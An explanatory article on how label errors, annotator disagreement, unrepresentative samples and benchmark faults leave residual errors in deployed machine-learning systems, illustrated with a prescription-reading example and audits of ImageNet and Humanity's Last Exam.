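# Data quality, dataset size and the errors that remain in deployed AI systems

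## What clean, representative and large datasets are meant to guarantee

Most AI systems now in use come out of machine learning. Developers collect examples of a task and fit a mathematical model to them, and the model then handles new cases without anyone having written rules for them. Much depends on the examples, so developers spend heavily on checking the labels, trying to sample the right mix of cases, and collecting as many as they can afford. The finished systems still make mistakes. A mistake that persists after developers have cleaned, balanced and enlarged the data is a residual failure, and nobody can tell how many of those to expect just from how good the dataset looks.

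### Training and the held-out test

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants software that reads scanned prescriptions and outputs the drug and the dose. It gathers tens of thousands of old scans and pays people to type out what each one prescribes. These typed answers are called labels. Annotation is the general word for the labels, ratings or comparisons that people or models attach to data. At the start of training, the model's internal numbers, called parameters, are arbitrary. The model produces an answer for a scan, a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the label, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After enough rounds, the model's answers match most of the labels.

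That match proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorise its examples. Developers therefore set aside some of the labelled scans before training and score the finished model on them, which is called a held-out test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and sent the dataset to other researchers by post. The American defence research agency DARPA made held-out testing the norm in the late 1980s, after decades of funding researchers who promised far more than they delivered.

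Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish a model's empirical error, its average error on the held-out examples (20 wrong out of 1,000 is 2%), from its expected error, the average it would show over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if there are enough test examples, they played no part in building the model, and they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, meaning a source that yields each kind of case with a certain frequency. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this result as a contract that covers only aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

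It is fairly easy to collect enough test cases. With 1,000 test scans, a measured error of 2% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and with 100,000 scans about 0.04. Making sure the cases are independent is harder. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If segments from the same person appear in both the training and test sets, the score can be too high as an estimate of how the system will perform on new patients. For that purpose, the dataset has 30 independent cases, not 600. Repeating the split many times makes the score very stable but doesn't correct this error.

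### Three measures and their targets

Careful annotation is meant to reduce label noise, meaning labels that differ from the intended answer. It involves clear instructions, several annotators per item, and experts who settle disputes. If an annotator types "10 mg" where the doctor wrote "1.0 mg", training pushes the model towards the mistake. Worse, a similar mistake in the test set counts against a model that reads the dose correctly.

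A representative sample contains each kind of case about as often as the population it stands for. If almost all the scans instead come from large hospitals, the model may read rural clinics' forms badly because it has hardly ever seen one. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that training data for medical triage need the same statistical properties as the patients the system will serve, and that even records from a hospital elsewhere in the same country might degrade its performance.

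A model fitted to a few hundred scans would have turned out noticeably different if it had been fitted to another random batch. Statisticians call this variance, and Baygin and colleagues note that a larger dataset may reduce it. A larger dataset is also more likely to include uncommon drugs and odd handwriting.

### What it would mean to predict failure

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance how often a system will fail, on which inputs, and how badly. A low average error indicates how often it will fail, but not on which inputs or how badly.

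The pharmacy in the earlier example might have to choose between two readers that each make 20 errors in 1,000 scans. Reader A gets half of the 40 faxed prescriptions wrong and makes no other errors, while reader B's errors follow no pattern that anyone can find. The pharmacy can catch all of A's errors by having a person check the 40 faxes, but to catch all of B's it would have to check all 1,000 scans. Errors also differ in how dangerous they are. If 19 of B's errors garble a brand name and the other turns 1.0 mg into 10 mg, a reader C that garbled 20 brand names and got no doses wrong would be far safer, with the same 2% error rate.

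*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds in 62.5% of cases. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, so a simple curve in one variable predicts either quite well. Predicting the failures of two others requires both variables. The last two fail in a complicated pattern, if there is one at all. The paper argues that, other things being equal, the more predictable system is better. This seems right, because a driver who knows that a system fails in fog can stay home when it's foggy.

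A system's worst failures may be far more severe than its average one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern among AI agents (systems that take actions as well as give answers) in which most failures are benign and some are catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes accuracy scores for not distinguishing a formatting slip from a deleted file.

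The word "predictability" also has narrower uses. Rabanser and colleagues call an agent predictable when its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models' scores can be predicted, defines predictability in terms of the probability of a valid output given past behaviour. Both definitions mostly concern which inputs will lead to failures, and neither covers how much harm a failure does.

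### From measured error to error in use

Even the error rate measured on a held-out test applies only to the test's own data source and labels. A little algebra shows how that rate differs from the one the pharmacy needs.

Let P be the distribution that the training and test data came from, and Q the distribution the system meets in deployment. Let y be the label that the annotators recorded and y* the label they should have recorded. R is the error rate, so R(P, y) is the share of cases from P on which the model disagrees with the recorded label. The pharmacy cares about R(Q, y*), the share of real prescriptions that the model gets truly wrong. Then:

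R(Q, y*) = R(P, y) + [R(P, y*) − R(P, y)] + [R(Q, y*) − R(P, y*)]

This holds without any assumption about models or data, because the terms on the right cancel until only R(Q, y*) remains. Writing it out separates the pieces, each of which has its own cause and its own measure aimed at it.

| Term | Name | Pharmacy example | Measure chiefly aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(P, y) | measured error | 2% | scale |
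| R(P, y*) − R(P, y) | annotation gap | 3% | careful annotation |
| R(Q, y*) − R(P, y*) | deployment gap | 6% | representative sampling |
| R(Q, y*) | error in use | 11% | |

The pharmacy could arrive at those figures from a test of 1,000 scans. The model disagrees with the label on 20 of them, which gives the 2%. But 40 of the labels are wrong because the annotators misread an old abbreviation. The model learned the same misreading from its training data and repeats it on 35 of those 40 scans, and the test counts those answers as correct. On the other 5, the model gives the right answer and the test counts it as wrong. The real number of errors is 20 − 5 + 35 = 50, or 5%, so the annotation gap is 3 points.

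Next, the chain expands into a region whose clinics use a different form. The old forms are now 80% of the load, and the model still gets 5% of them wrong. The new forms are the other 20%, and it gets 35% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%, which is a deployment gap of 6 points and more than five times the 2% the developer saw. The held-out test could not have exposed this, since its labels came from the same annotators and its scans from the same clinics. Ten times as many scans from those clinics, typed by those annotators, would mainly reduce the 2%.

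The gaps can also be negative. The annotation gap equals the share of cases where the model repeats a wrong label, minus the share where the model is right and the label is wrong. If the second share is larger, the gap is negative and the test makes the model look worse than it is. Something like this happened with τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. An earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues restricted the test to the other 26, accuracy rose for all the agents.

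The identity has two limits. It uses averages, so it covers how often a model errs, but not on which inputs or how badly. It also describes a single model, while the same dataset can produce many. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equally good held-out scores can behave very differently in deployment, even when they differ only in the random starting point of training. A second model trained on the pharmacy's data might have the same 2% held-out error but a deployment gap of 1 or 12 percentage points.

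The two gaps are also harder to estimate in practice than the measured error, which the developer can see directly. Estimating the annotation gap requires a second, better set of labels, and estimating the deployment gap requires correctly labelled cases from a deployment that may not have started yet.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law has turned these measures into duties. The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification and some AI built into regulated products, and Article 10 covers their data. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used for training, validation (choosing between versions of a model) and testing must suit the system's intended purpose, be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", be complete and free of errors. Providers must manage labelling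 and cleaning, assess whether they have enough suitable data, examine the data for biases, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

The European Commission's summary, which has no legal force, omits the qualifying words in Article 10 and describes datasets that are simply representative and free of errors, a standard that hardly any large dataset could meet. The binding text requires effort in proportion to the purpose. It sets no maximum error rate, and a provider could make every effort it requires and still not know whether its system will be wrong 2% or 11% of the time.

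The duties also do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, sets them to start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would follow. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their designs later change significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

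### How far good data can go

Opinions differ on how much of the 11% a developer could remove by improving the data. On the most hopeful view, better data will remove most of the errors that matter. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) presents the case for this view. It cites a 2024 review in which Jakubik and colleagues argue that many failures of deployed systems trace back to data collection and curation rather than model design, and a much older argument that performance gains come more from scale and coverage than from refining the algorithm. This is decent evidence about where failures come from, but weaker evidence that anyone could have fixed the data in time, since a coverage gap (a kind of case that occurs in deployment but barely appears in the data) is much easier to see once the system has failed on it.

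Others think good data are necessary but that developers also need other measures, such as designs that favour consistent behaviour, minimum reliability thresholds before release, and human review where an error could have serious consequences. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal over the period while overall reliability rose only a little, although the newer models produced more accurate confidence estimates and broke fewer rules. Agents that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others. The experiment did not vary the training data, so it doesn't rule out that better data would help, but it suggests that higher accuracy doesn't by itself make a model reliable.

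Sceptics hold that systems learned from data cannot be made predictable enough for the highest stakes. Chatham House contends that for a sufficiently complex task all data are "garbage", because they are always more limited and more biased than the reality they represent, and that data which were representative when collected do not stay so. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) even refers to the "impossibility" of predicting performance on a new dataset. Neither source fully supports the sceptics' conclusion, because Chatham House is arguing against governments that hoard data, and trouble with satellite images doesn't establish a limit for every learned system. But the highest-stakes uses do require very low error rates. American aviation regulators, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight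 hours. Even if each test case stood for an hour of flight, a million clean and representative cases without a failure would be thousands of times too few to confirm that rate.

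## Label mistakes and disagreement between annotators

Wrong labels accounted for 3 of the 11 percentage points of error in the pharmacy example. Developers of real systems rarely know that figure, but if they pay for several annotators per item, they can see that people sometimes give different answers. For example, three of the five people reading a prescription might type one thing and the other two might type another. That could happen for three quite different reasons.

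Annotators transcribing a scanned prescription may disagree for several reasons. Some may have made a mistake they would correct on a second look, such as typing hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, when the scan clearly says hydroxyzine, an antihistamine with a similar name. The scan may also be ambiguous. If there is a smudge where the decimal point might be, nobody can tell from the image whether the dose is 1.0 mg or 10 mg. The doctor knows, but the dataset doesn't include that information. Competent people may also differ on the question itself. If the task includes marking urgent prescriptions, two experienced pharmacists can read every word correctly and still disagree because they have different thresholds for urgency.

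The slip, the smudged scan and the disagreement over what counts as urgent all appear in the dataset as 3–2 splits, but they call for different remedies. Someone should correct the slip. Annotators need more information to read the smudged scan, probably from a phone call to the doctor. More checking won't settle what counts as urgent until the chain defines the word, and it may not settle it even then.

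### Why independent slips are the easy case

Slips do little harm if annotators make them independently, because a vote removes most of them. Say a question has two possible answers and each annotator is right 80% of the time. A majority of five is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

Five mediocre annotators are therefore right 94% of the time, and eleven of them about 99%.

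This arithmetic holds only if every item is equally easy. The same 80% average could come from annotators who are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the scans and only 40% of the time on the rest. A majority of five is then right 86% of the time overall, and a majority of eleven 85%. Adding annotators lowers accuracy slightly because a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer on the hard scans. Voting fails in the same way when annotators share the same errors.

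### Noise that is spread evenly and noise that is not

Many training sets have only one label per item, so a majority vote can't correct mistakes. How much the wrong labels degrade the model depends on which items are mislabeled.

Take a yes-or-no question, and let η(x) be the probability that the right answer for input x is yes. The best possible classifier answers yes when η(x) is above 1/2. Now suppose that a fraction ρ of the labels flip at random, regardless of the input. Among the recorded labels, the share of yes answers for input x becomes

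η̃(x) = (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η(x)

Suppose each example has a correct label of 0 or 1, and annotators record the wrong one with probability ρ, whatever the example. Let η(x) be the probability that the correct label is 1 for input x. The recorded label is then 1 with probability (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)). As long as ρ is below 1/2, this probability is above 1/2 exactly when η(x) is, so with unlimited data the noisy and clean labels lead to the same classifier.

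Label noise at rate ρ reduces the contrast between yes cases and no cases to 1 − 2ρ times its original size, so a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples to see it equally clearly. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. A large network trained on limited data can also memorise individual wrong labels, which the formula doesn't account for.

Label noise that affects one class more than the other changes the best classifier. Suppose annotators miss 40% of the urgent prescriptions but never mark a routine one as urgent. A prescription whose probability of being urgent is η(x) is then labelled urgent with probability η̃(x) = 0.6η(x), which is above 1/2 only when η(x) is above 0.83. A model fitted to those labels would classify a prescription that is 80% likely to be urgent as routine. A developer who knows the two error rates can compensate by lowering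 the threshold.

Noise concentrated on particular inputs is much harder to compensate for than evenly spread noise. The pharmacy's annotators misread an old abbreviation. If 70% of the labels on scans with that abbreviation are wrong, the best fit to the labels is wrong on those scans, and adding more scans typed by the same people will only increase the model's confidence in the mistake. The overall noise rate is a poor guide to the damage, because this could happen in a dataset with 4% wrong labels overall, while evenly spread noise of 20% would not have changed the best classifier.

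### Estimating who is reliable

A simple vote gives every annotator the same weight. If some are better than others, it would make sense to trust them more, but working out who is better seems to require the right answers, which the developer lacks. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that avoids this problem by estimating the answers and the annotators' reliability together, using each to estimate the other.

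Each annotator gets a table, called a confusion matrix, of the probability of giving each label for each possible true answer. The matrix can record habits as well as overall accuracy, such as an annotator who says "tie" whenever the choice is difficult. The method starts from a rough guess at the true answers, usually the majority votes, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current matrices, and how common each answer is overall, it computes the probability of each possible true answer for every item.
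2. Using those probabilities, it re-estimates the matrices and the overall frequencies. An annotator's entry for "writes k when the truth is t" is the share of k among that person's labels, with each item weighted by its probability of being a t.

Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Caro are each right 60% of the time, and half of all prescriptions are urgent. Ana marks one as urgent and the other two mark it as routine. The weight for "urgent" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for "routine" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So the prescription is urgent with probability 0.144/0.180, or 80%, even though most of the annotators marked it as routine. The next step re-estimates each annotator's accuracy, counting this item as 0.8 of a correct answer for Ana and 0.2 each for Ben and Caro. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

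Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to people's comparisons of chatbot answers. They note that each round raises the likelihood of the observed labels, but the process can stop at a local optimum, which may not be the best solution. The method also needs a fair number of labels per person. In one of their datasets, with 227 annotators, most reliability scores were between 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The very low scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

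The multiplication in the example is valid only if the annotators err independently, given the true answer. If two people had learned the same wrong reading of an abbreviation, the method would treat their matching labels as independent confirmation and rate both people highly. The method also assumes that a true answer exists, so a pharmacist with a stricter idea of urgency than everyone else will be rated unreliable.

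### Confident learning

Dawid–Skene helps little when each item has a single label. Confident learning, a five-step method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2019), looks for wrong labels by comparing the labels with a model's predictions.

1. Train models so that every example gets predicted probabilities from a model that never saw that example. The usual way is to split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
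2. Set a threshold for each class: the average probability that the model gives to the class among the examples labelled with it. If the model gives hydralazine an average of 0.7 on scans labelled hydralazine, the threshold for hydralazine is 0.7. A class that the model finds difficult thus gets a lower bar.
3. Count the confident disagreements. A scan labelled hydroxyzine to which the model gives 0.75 for hydralazine goes into the cell "labelled hydroxyzine, probably hydralazine". An example that passes several thresholds goes to the most probable class.
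4. Rescale the counts to cover the whole dataset. If 80 of the 100 scans labelled hydroxyzine pass the threshold for that drug, 10 pass the one for hydralazine and 10 pass neither, the estimate is about 89 right labels and 11 wrong ones.
5. Add up the estimated errors over all the classes, and flag that many examples for people to check. The ones to flag are those where the probability of the recorded label falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

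Confident learning assumes that label noise depends only on the true class, for example that annotators mislabel tigers as cheetahs at the same rate whatever the picture looks like. A more serious problem is that the model is trained on the same kind of labels it is supposed to check. If nearly all annotators misread an old abbreviation, the model would learn the same error and fail to flag the wrong labels. The method is best at finding mistakes that are inconsistent with most of the data.

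### What the 2021 audit of ten test sets found

In the best-known use of the method, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller ran it on the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). They then showed flagged items to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with five workers per item. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

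On average across the ten sets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors, so the algorithm was wrong about nearly half. For example, it wrongly flagged a view of a runway from a cockpit that was correctly labeled "airplane". The confirmed errors made up at least 3.3% of labels on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. In the validation set of ImageNet, an influential collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or nearly 6%.

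These estimates are low because the workers looked only at flagged items. Experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures, spending about 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' 5 seconds. They found something wrong with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the algorithm had left 89% of the pictures unflagged, the true share of faulty labels is probably nearer 20%.

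Much of what the audit counted as label error was ambiguity or difference of opinion. Of the 2,916 ImageNet cases, only 1,428 had a clearly better label that most workers agreed on. In 597, most workers thought that both the recorded label and the suggested one fitted, in 293 most thought that neither did, and in 598 there was no majority. In IMDB, a set of film reviews marked positive or negative, 552 of the 725 errors were cases where workers did not agree.

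The wrong labels mostly did not mislead anyone about which model was best. When Northcutt and colleagues re-scored 34 ImageNet models on the full corrected test set, the ranking hardly changed. It changed drastically when they scored the models only on the 1,428 pictures whose labels could be corrected. NASNet-large, a big network that ranked first by the original labels, ranked 29th by the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. NASNet-large had reproduced the wrong label on 20% of those pictures, and ResNet-18 on under 7%. The bigger network had apparently learned more of the annotators' habits, which is also how the pharmacy's model came to repeat 35 of its annotators' 40 mistakes.

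The comparison may be somewhat biased, because the flags and suggested corrections came from a ResNet-50, which could favour networks of the same family. But the practical warning seems fair, because everyday datasets often have more label errors than famous ones. The audit estimates that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if these mislabelled pictures made up about 9% of the test instead of 2.9%. A similar reversal on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, rests on only 18 pictures and deserves much less weight.

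### Audits of language-model tests

Tests of language models also contain faulty questions, which matter more as scores rise. When a model gets 60% of a test right, a few faulty questions account for little of its measured error, but at 95% they may account for most of it.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models questions from fifteen older tests that the field regarded as nearly solved. They then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong recorded answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The table gives the average number of errors per model on four of the tests, before and after this cleaning.

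| Test | Questions at the start | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

In the 14 tests where they could make this comparison, the share ranged from 0% to 93% and was more than half in 8 of them. Few of these faults were strictly wrong answer keys. Out of some 3,000 questions, Vendrow and colleagues corrected 26 answers and removed 310 questions as badly written. One of the removed questions, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", came from an attempt to produce unanswerable questions by editing good ones.

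The cleaning also exposed model failures that people had dismissed as label noise. As of January 2025, almost every model still got some simple questions wrong, and some of the failures had a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85% of the time.

Newer models still have this problem in a milder form. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a prompt. These results show that bad answer keys can't explain all of the models' errors, but they don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the prompts were chosen so that a failure would be surprising.

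Hard tests are more difficult to audit because few people can check the answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, in a paper of the same name, as a test at the limit of expert knowledge. It has had at least four rounds of checking. Its makers ran the first, a public bug bounty. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, in April 2025 they removed the errors that people had correctly reported and finalized the set at 2,500 questions.

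FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The exam's makers have pointed out that such figures depend on the rule for flagging an answer. On a set of health questions, experts disputed 18% of the answers under the makers' own rule, but 25% if one expert's disagreement was enough to flag an answer.

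*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026) reported that 16 of 99 physics questions its researchers reviewed closely had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

The most thorough check is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house reviewers made the final decision. They passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired and passed another 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain, noting for each why it was uncertain and what kind of specialist could settle it. The reviewers passed a question unchanged only if they saw no serious risk of ambiguity, and they often marked one "uncertain" just because they lacked the expertise to judge it. These counts therefore don't show that three quarters of the exam is faulty.

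Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may come from how the audit found errors. A question gets noticed when the models' answers differ from the key, but probably not when they all match a wrong key, so the audit will tend to find the errors that lowered the models' scores. The audit by Vendrow and colleagues has the same limitation, so they call their count of faults a lower bound.

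Rechecking the questions that almost every model gets wrong takes little work and can reveal wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes rechecking every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly in three statistics exams. This found two wrong keys among the 25 questions of a high-school exam and none in the other two exams.

Test makers have started to act on such findings. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, replaced *Humanity's Last Exam* in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. It also revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in a test of its own. Such revisions can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with an earlier expert revision of 100 of the same mathematics questions, and found one question where an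 expert had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### Disagreement as information

All these audits look for one right answer and treat any other label as an error. For smudged scans and judgements of urgency, this approach loses information about how much the annotators disagreed. If three annotators say "urgent" and two say "routine", a dataset that keeps only the majority label contains the same entry as if all five had said "urgent".

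When annotators disagree, the choice of training target affects what a classifier learns. The usual loss is −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ is the target probability of label k and qₖ is the model's. It is smallest when q equals p. If 60% of annotators label a pharmacy prescription "urgent" and that single label becomes the target, p is 1 for "urgent", and training pushes the model towards complete certainty. Label-distribution training uses the annotators' 60/40 split as the target, so the loss is smallest when the model gives a 60% chance that the prescription is urgent. The pharmacy could then send every prescription with an intermediate probability to a person.

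Information about disagreement between annotators is lost mainly when their votes are merged. Suppose 60% of annotators would label a certain kind of prescription "urgent". If a dataset has many such prescriptions, each labelled by one randomly chosen annotator, about 60% of the labels will be "urgent", and a model that doesn't memorise them will predict "urgent" with a probability near 0.6. Taking the majority vote for each prescription before training turns nearly all of those labels into "urgent".

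This kind of training is expensive because it takes many labels per item. Most datasets don't have them, though CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 with label probabilities derived from people's answers, is an exception. A model's own uncertainty may not be a good substitute. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 examples flagged by confident learning did not match the ones that people found doubtful.

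Ambiguity also limits the score that any model can get. Suppose that 80% of a test's items are clear, that people split 60–40 on the other 20%, and that the recorded label is the answer of one randomly chosen annotator. On the unclear items, the best strategy is to give the more popular answer, which matches the recorded label 60% of the time. The highest expected score is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. Object recognition researchers call such a ceiling "label convergence". Once a model reaches it, understanding the items better cannot raise its expected score. A model that reliably scores 95% must be using other information, perhaps that one annotator with predictable habits labelled all the forms from one clinic.

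The ceiling depends on the labelling procedure as well as on the items. If the recorded label is the majority vote of five annotators, it matches the more popular answer 68% of the time on the unclear items. This raises the ceiling to about 94%, even though the prescriptions are just as hard to read. Expert labels have a ceiling too. In the ImageNet review, the experts agreed on 77% of the pictures at first and had to discuss the rest.

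### What reliability-weighted training gained in 2026

Giving disputed items less weight is a middle option between forcing a single label and keeping the full split. Huang and colleagues tried this on preference data, in which people say which of two chatbot answers is better. Standard methods raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote.

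This version first uses Dawid–Skene to estimate the true preference for each pair and drops the ties. It then weights each remaining pair by how much the reliable annotators agree. The raw agreement score is 1 minus the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A further formula narrows the range of scores, so that with its simplest setting a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets a little under 60% of the weight of a unanimous one.

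They added this to three training methods and tested each with two models, two datasets and three scores, which makes 36 comparisons. Each score is the percentage of cases in which a judge preferred the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. The score rose in 32 comparisons and fell in 4, and 15 of the rises were statistically significant. The changes were small for two of the methods, including the widely used direct preference optimisation (DPO), and ranged from a loss of 1.1 percentage points to a gain of 3.0.

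The large gains, up to 20 points, came from a third method called SimPO. On one dataset, preference training with SimPO had cut a Llama model's score on hard questions from 36.9% to 6.1%. Reliability weighting raised it to 26.1%, still well below the original score. On a test of conversational quality, the reliability-weighted model scored 40.3%, compared with 30.3% for the model before preference training, after adjusting for the judge's bias towards long answers.

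Most of the benefit seems to come from the estimated preferences. When Huang and colleagues left these out and kept only the weights, one Llama model did about as well as with plain DPO. The estimation more than doubled the share of ties, from 12% to 29% in one dataset and from 12% to 32% in the other, so the improved models learned from fewer comparisons. Dropping the pairs that annotators had said they were least confident about helped less.

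The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One of the two datasets also lacked annotator identities, so the researchers treated each position in its list of ratings as if it were one annotator.

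## Errors that annotators share, and how preference training amplifies them

Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and reliability weighting all compare annotators with one another, so they can correct only the mistakes that some annotators make and others avoid. The pharmacy's old abbreviation is harder to correct because most of the people who typed the labels misread it the same way. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of reading it correctly. By the same arithmetic as before, a majority of five is then right only 32% of the time and a majority of 25 about 15%, so the chain would get better labels for these scans from one person than from 25.

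### Why extra annotators stop helping

Something similar happens when annotators give ratings on a scale. Say k people rate an item, each rating has variance σ², and any two ratings have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the average is

(1/k²)[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding annotators shrinks the (1 − ρ)/k term towards zero, but the variance of the average rating cannot fall below ρσ². If the correlation between annotators' errors is 0.1, averaging ten annotators reduces the variance to 19% of that of a single rating, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 11%. Adding more cannot reduce it below 10%, the level that ten annotators with independent errors would reach.

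Correlations of this size can arise without any contact between annotators. In the earlier example, each annotator is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the scans and 40% of the time on the rest. Because they find the same scans hard, the correlation between one annotator being right on a random scan and another being right on it is 0.25. By this measure, an unlimited number of them counts as four independent annotators.

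Annotators may also work for the same contractor, with the same training and instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has directly measured the correlation for this kind of work.

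The variance formula also leaves out the worst case, a bias that all annotators share, because variance measures only the scatter around the annotators' expected rating. If everyone rates long answers five points too high, the average will be five points too high even if ρ is zero.

### Writing habits that reveal the label

Annotators can share a habit that spoils a dataset even if every label is correct. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed premises to paid workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

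In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label, even though the hypothesis should not reveal the label without the premise. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it was right 52% to 54% of the time.

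It could do this because the workers had found quick ways to write the sentences. To contradict a premise, they often used a word like "nobody" or "never". To write something that might or might not be true, they added a reason or purpose, which made the sentence longer. To write something that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or a place with "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

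Models trained on the full task apparently learned these habits too. The best of three leading models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the examples that the simple classifier had guessed correctly and 72.7% on the others.

Careful relabelling would not have helped, because a sentence containing "nobody" really did contradict its premise. Filtering doesn't easily solve the problem either. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then appear mostly in the other two classes, which is a new clue to the label. Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance such habits across the labels, or to get workers to use more varied strategies.

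Some habits belong to individual annotators, and these matter more when a few people write most of the data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets, including a set of science questions called OpenBookQA. One person had written 24% of its examples, and a model could identify that person's questions quite reliably from the text. Adding the writer's identity to the model's input raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%.

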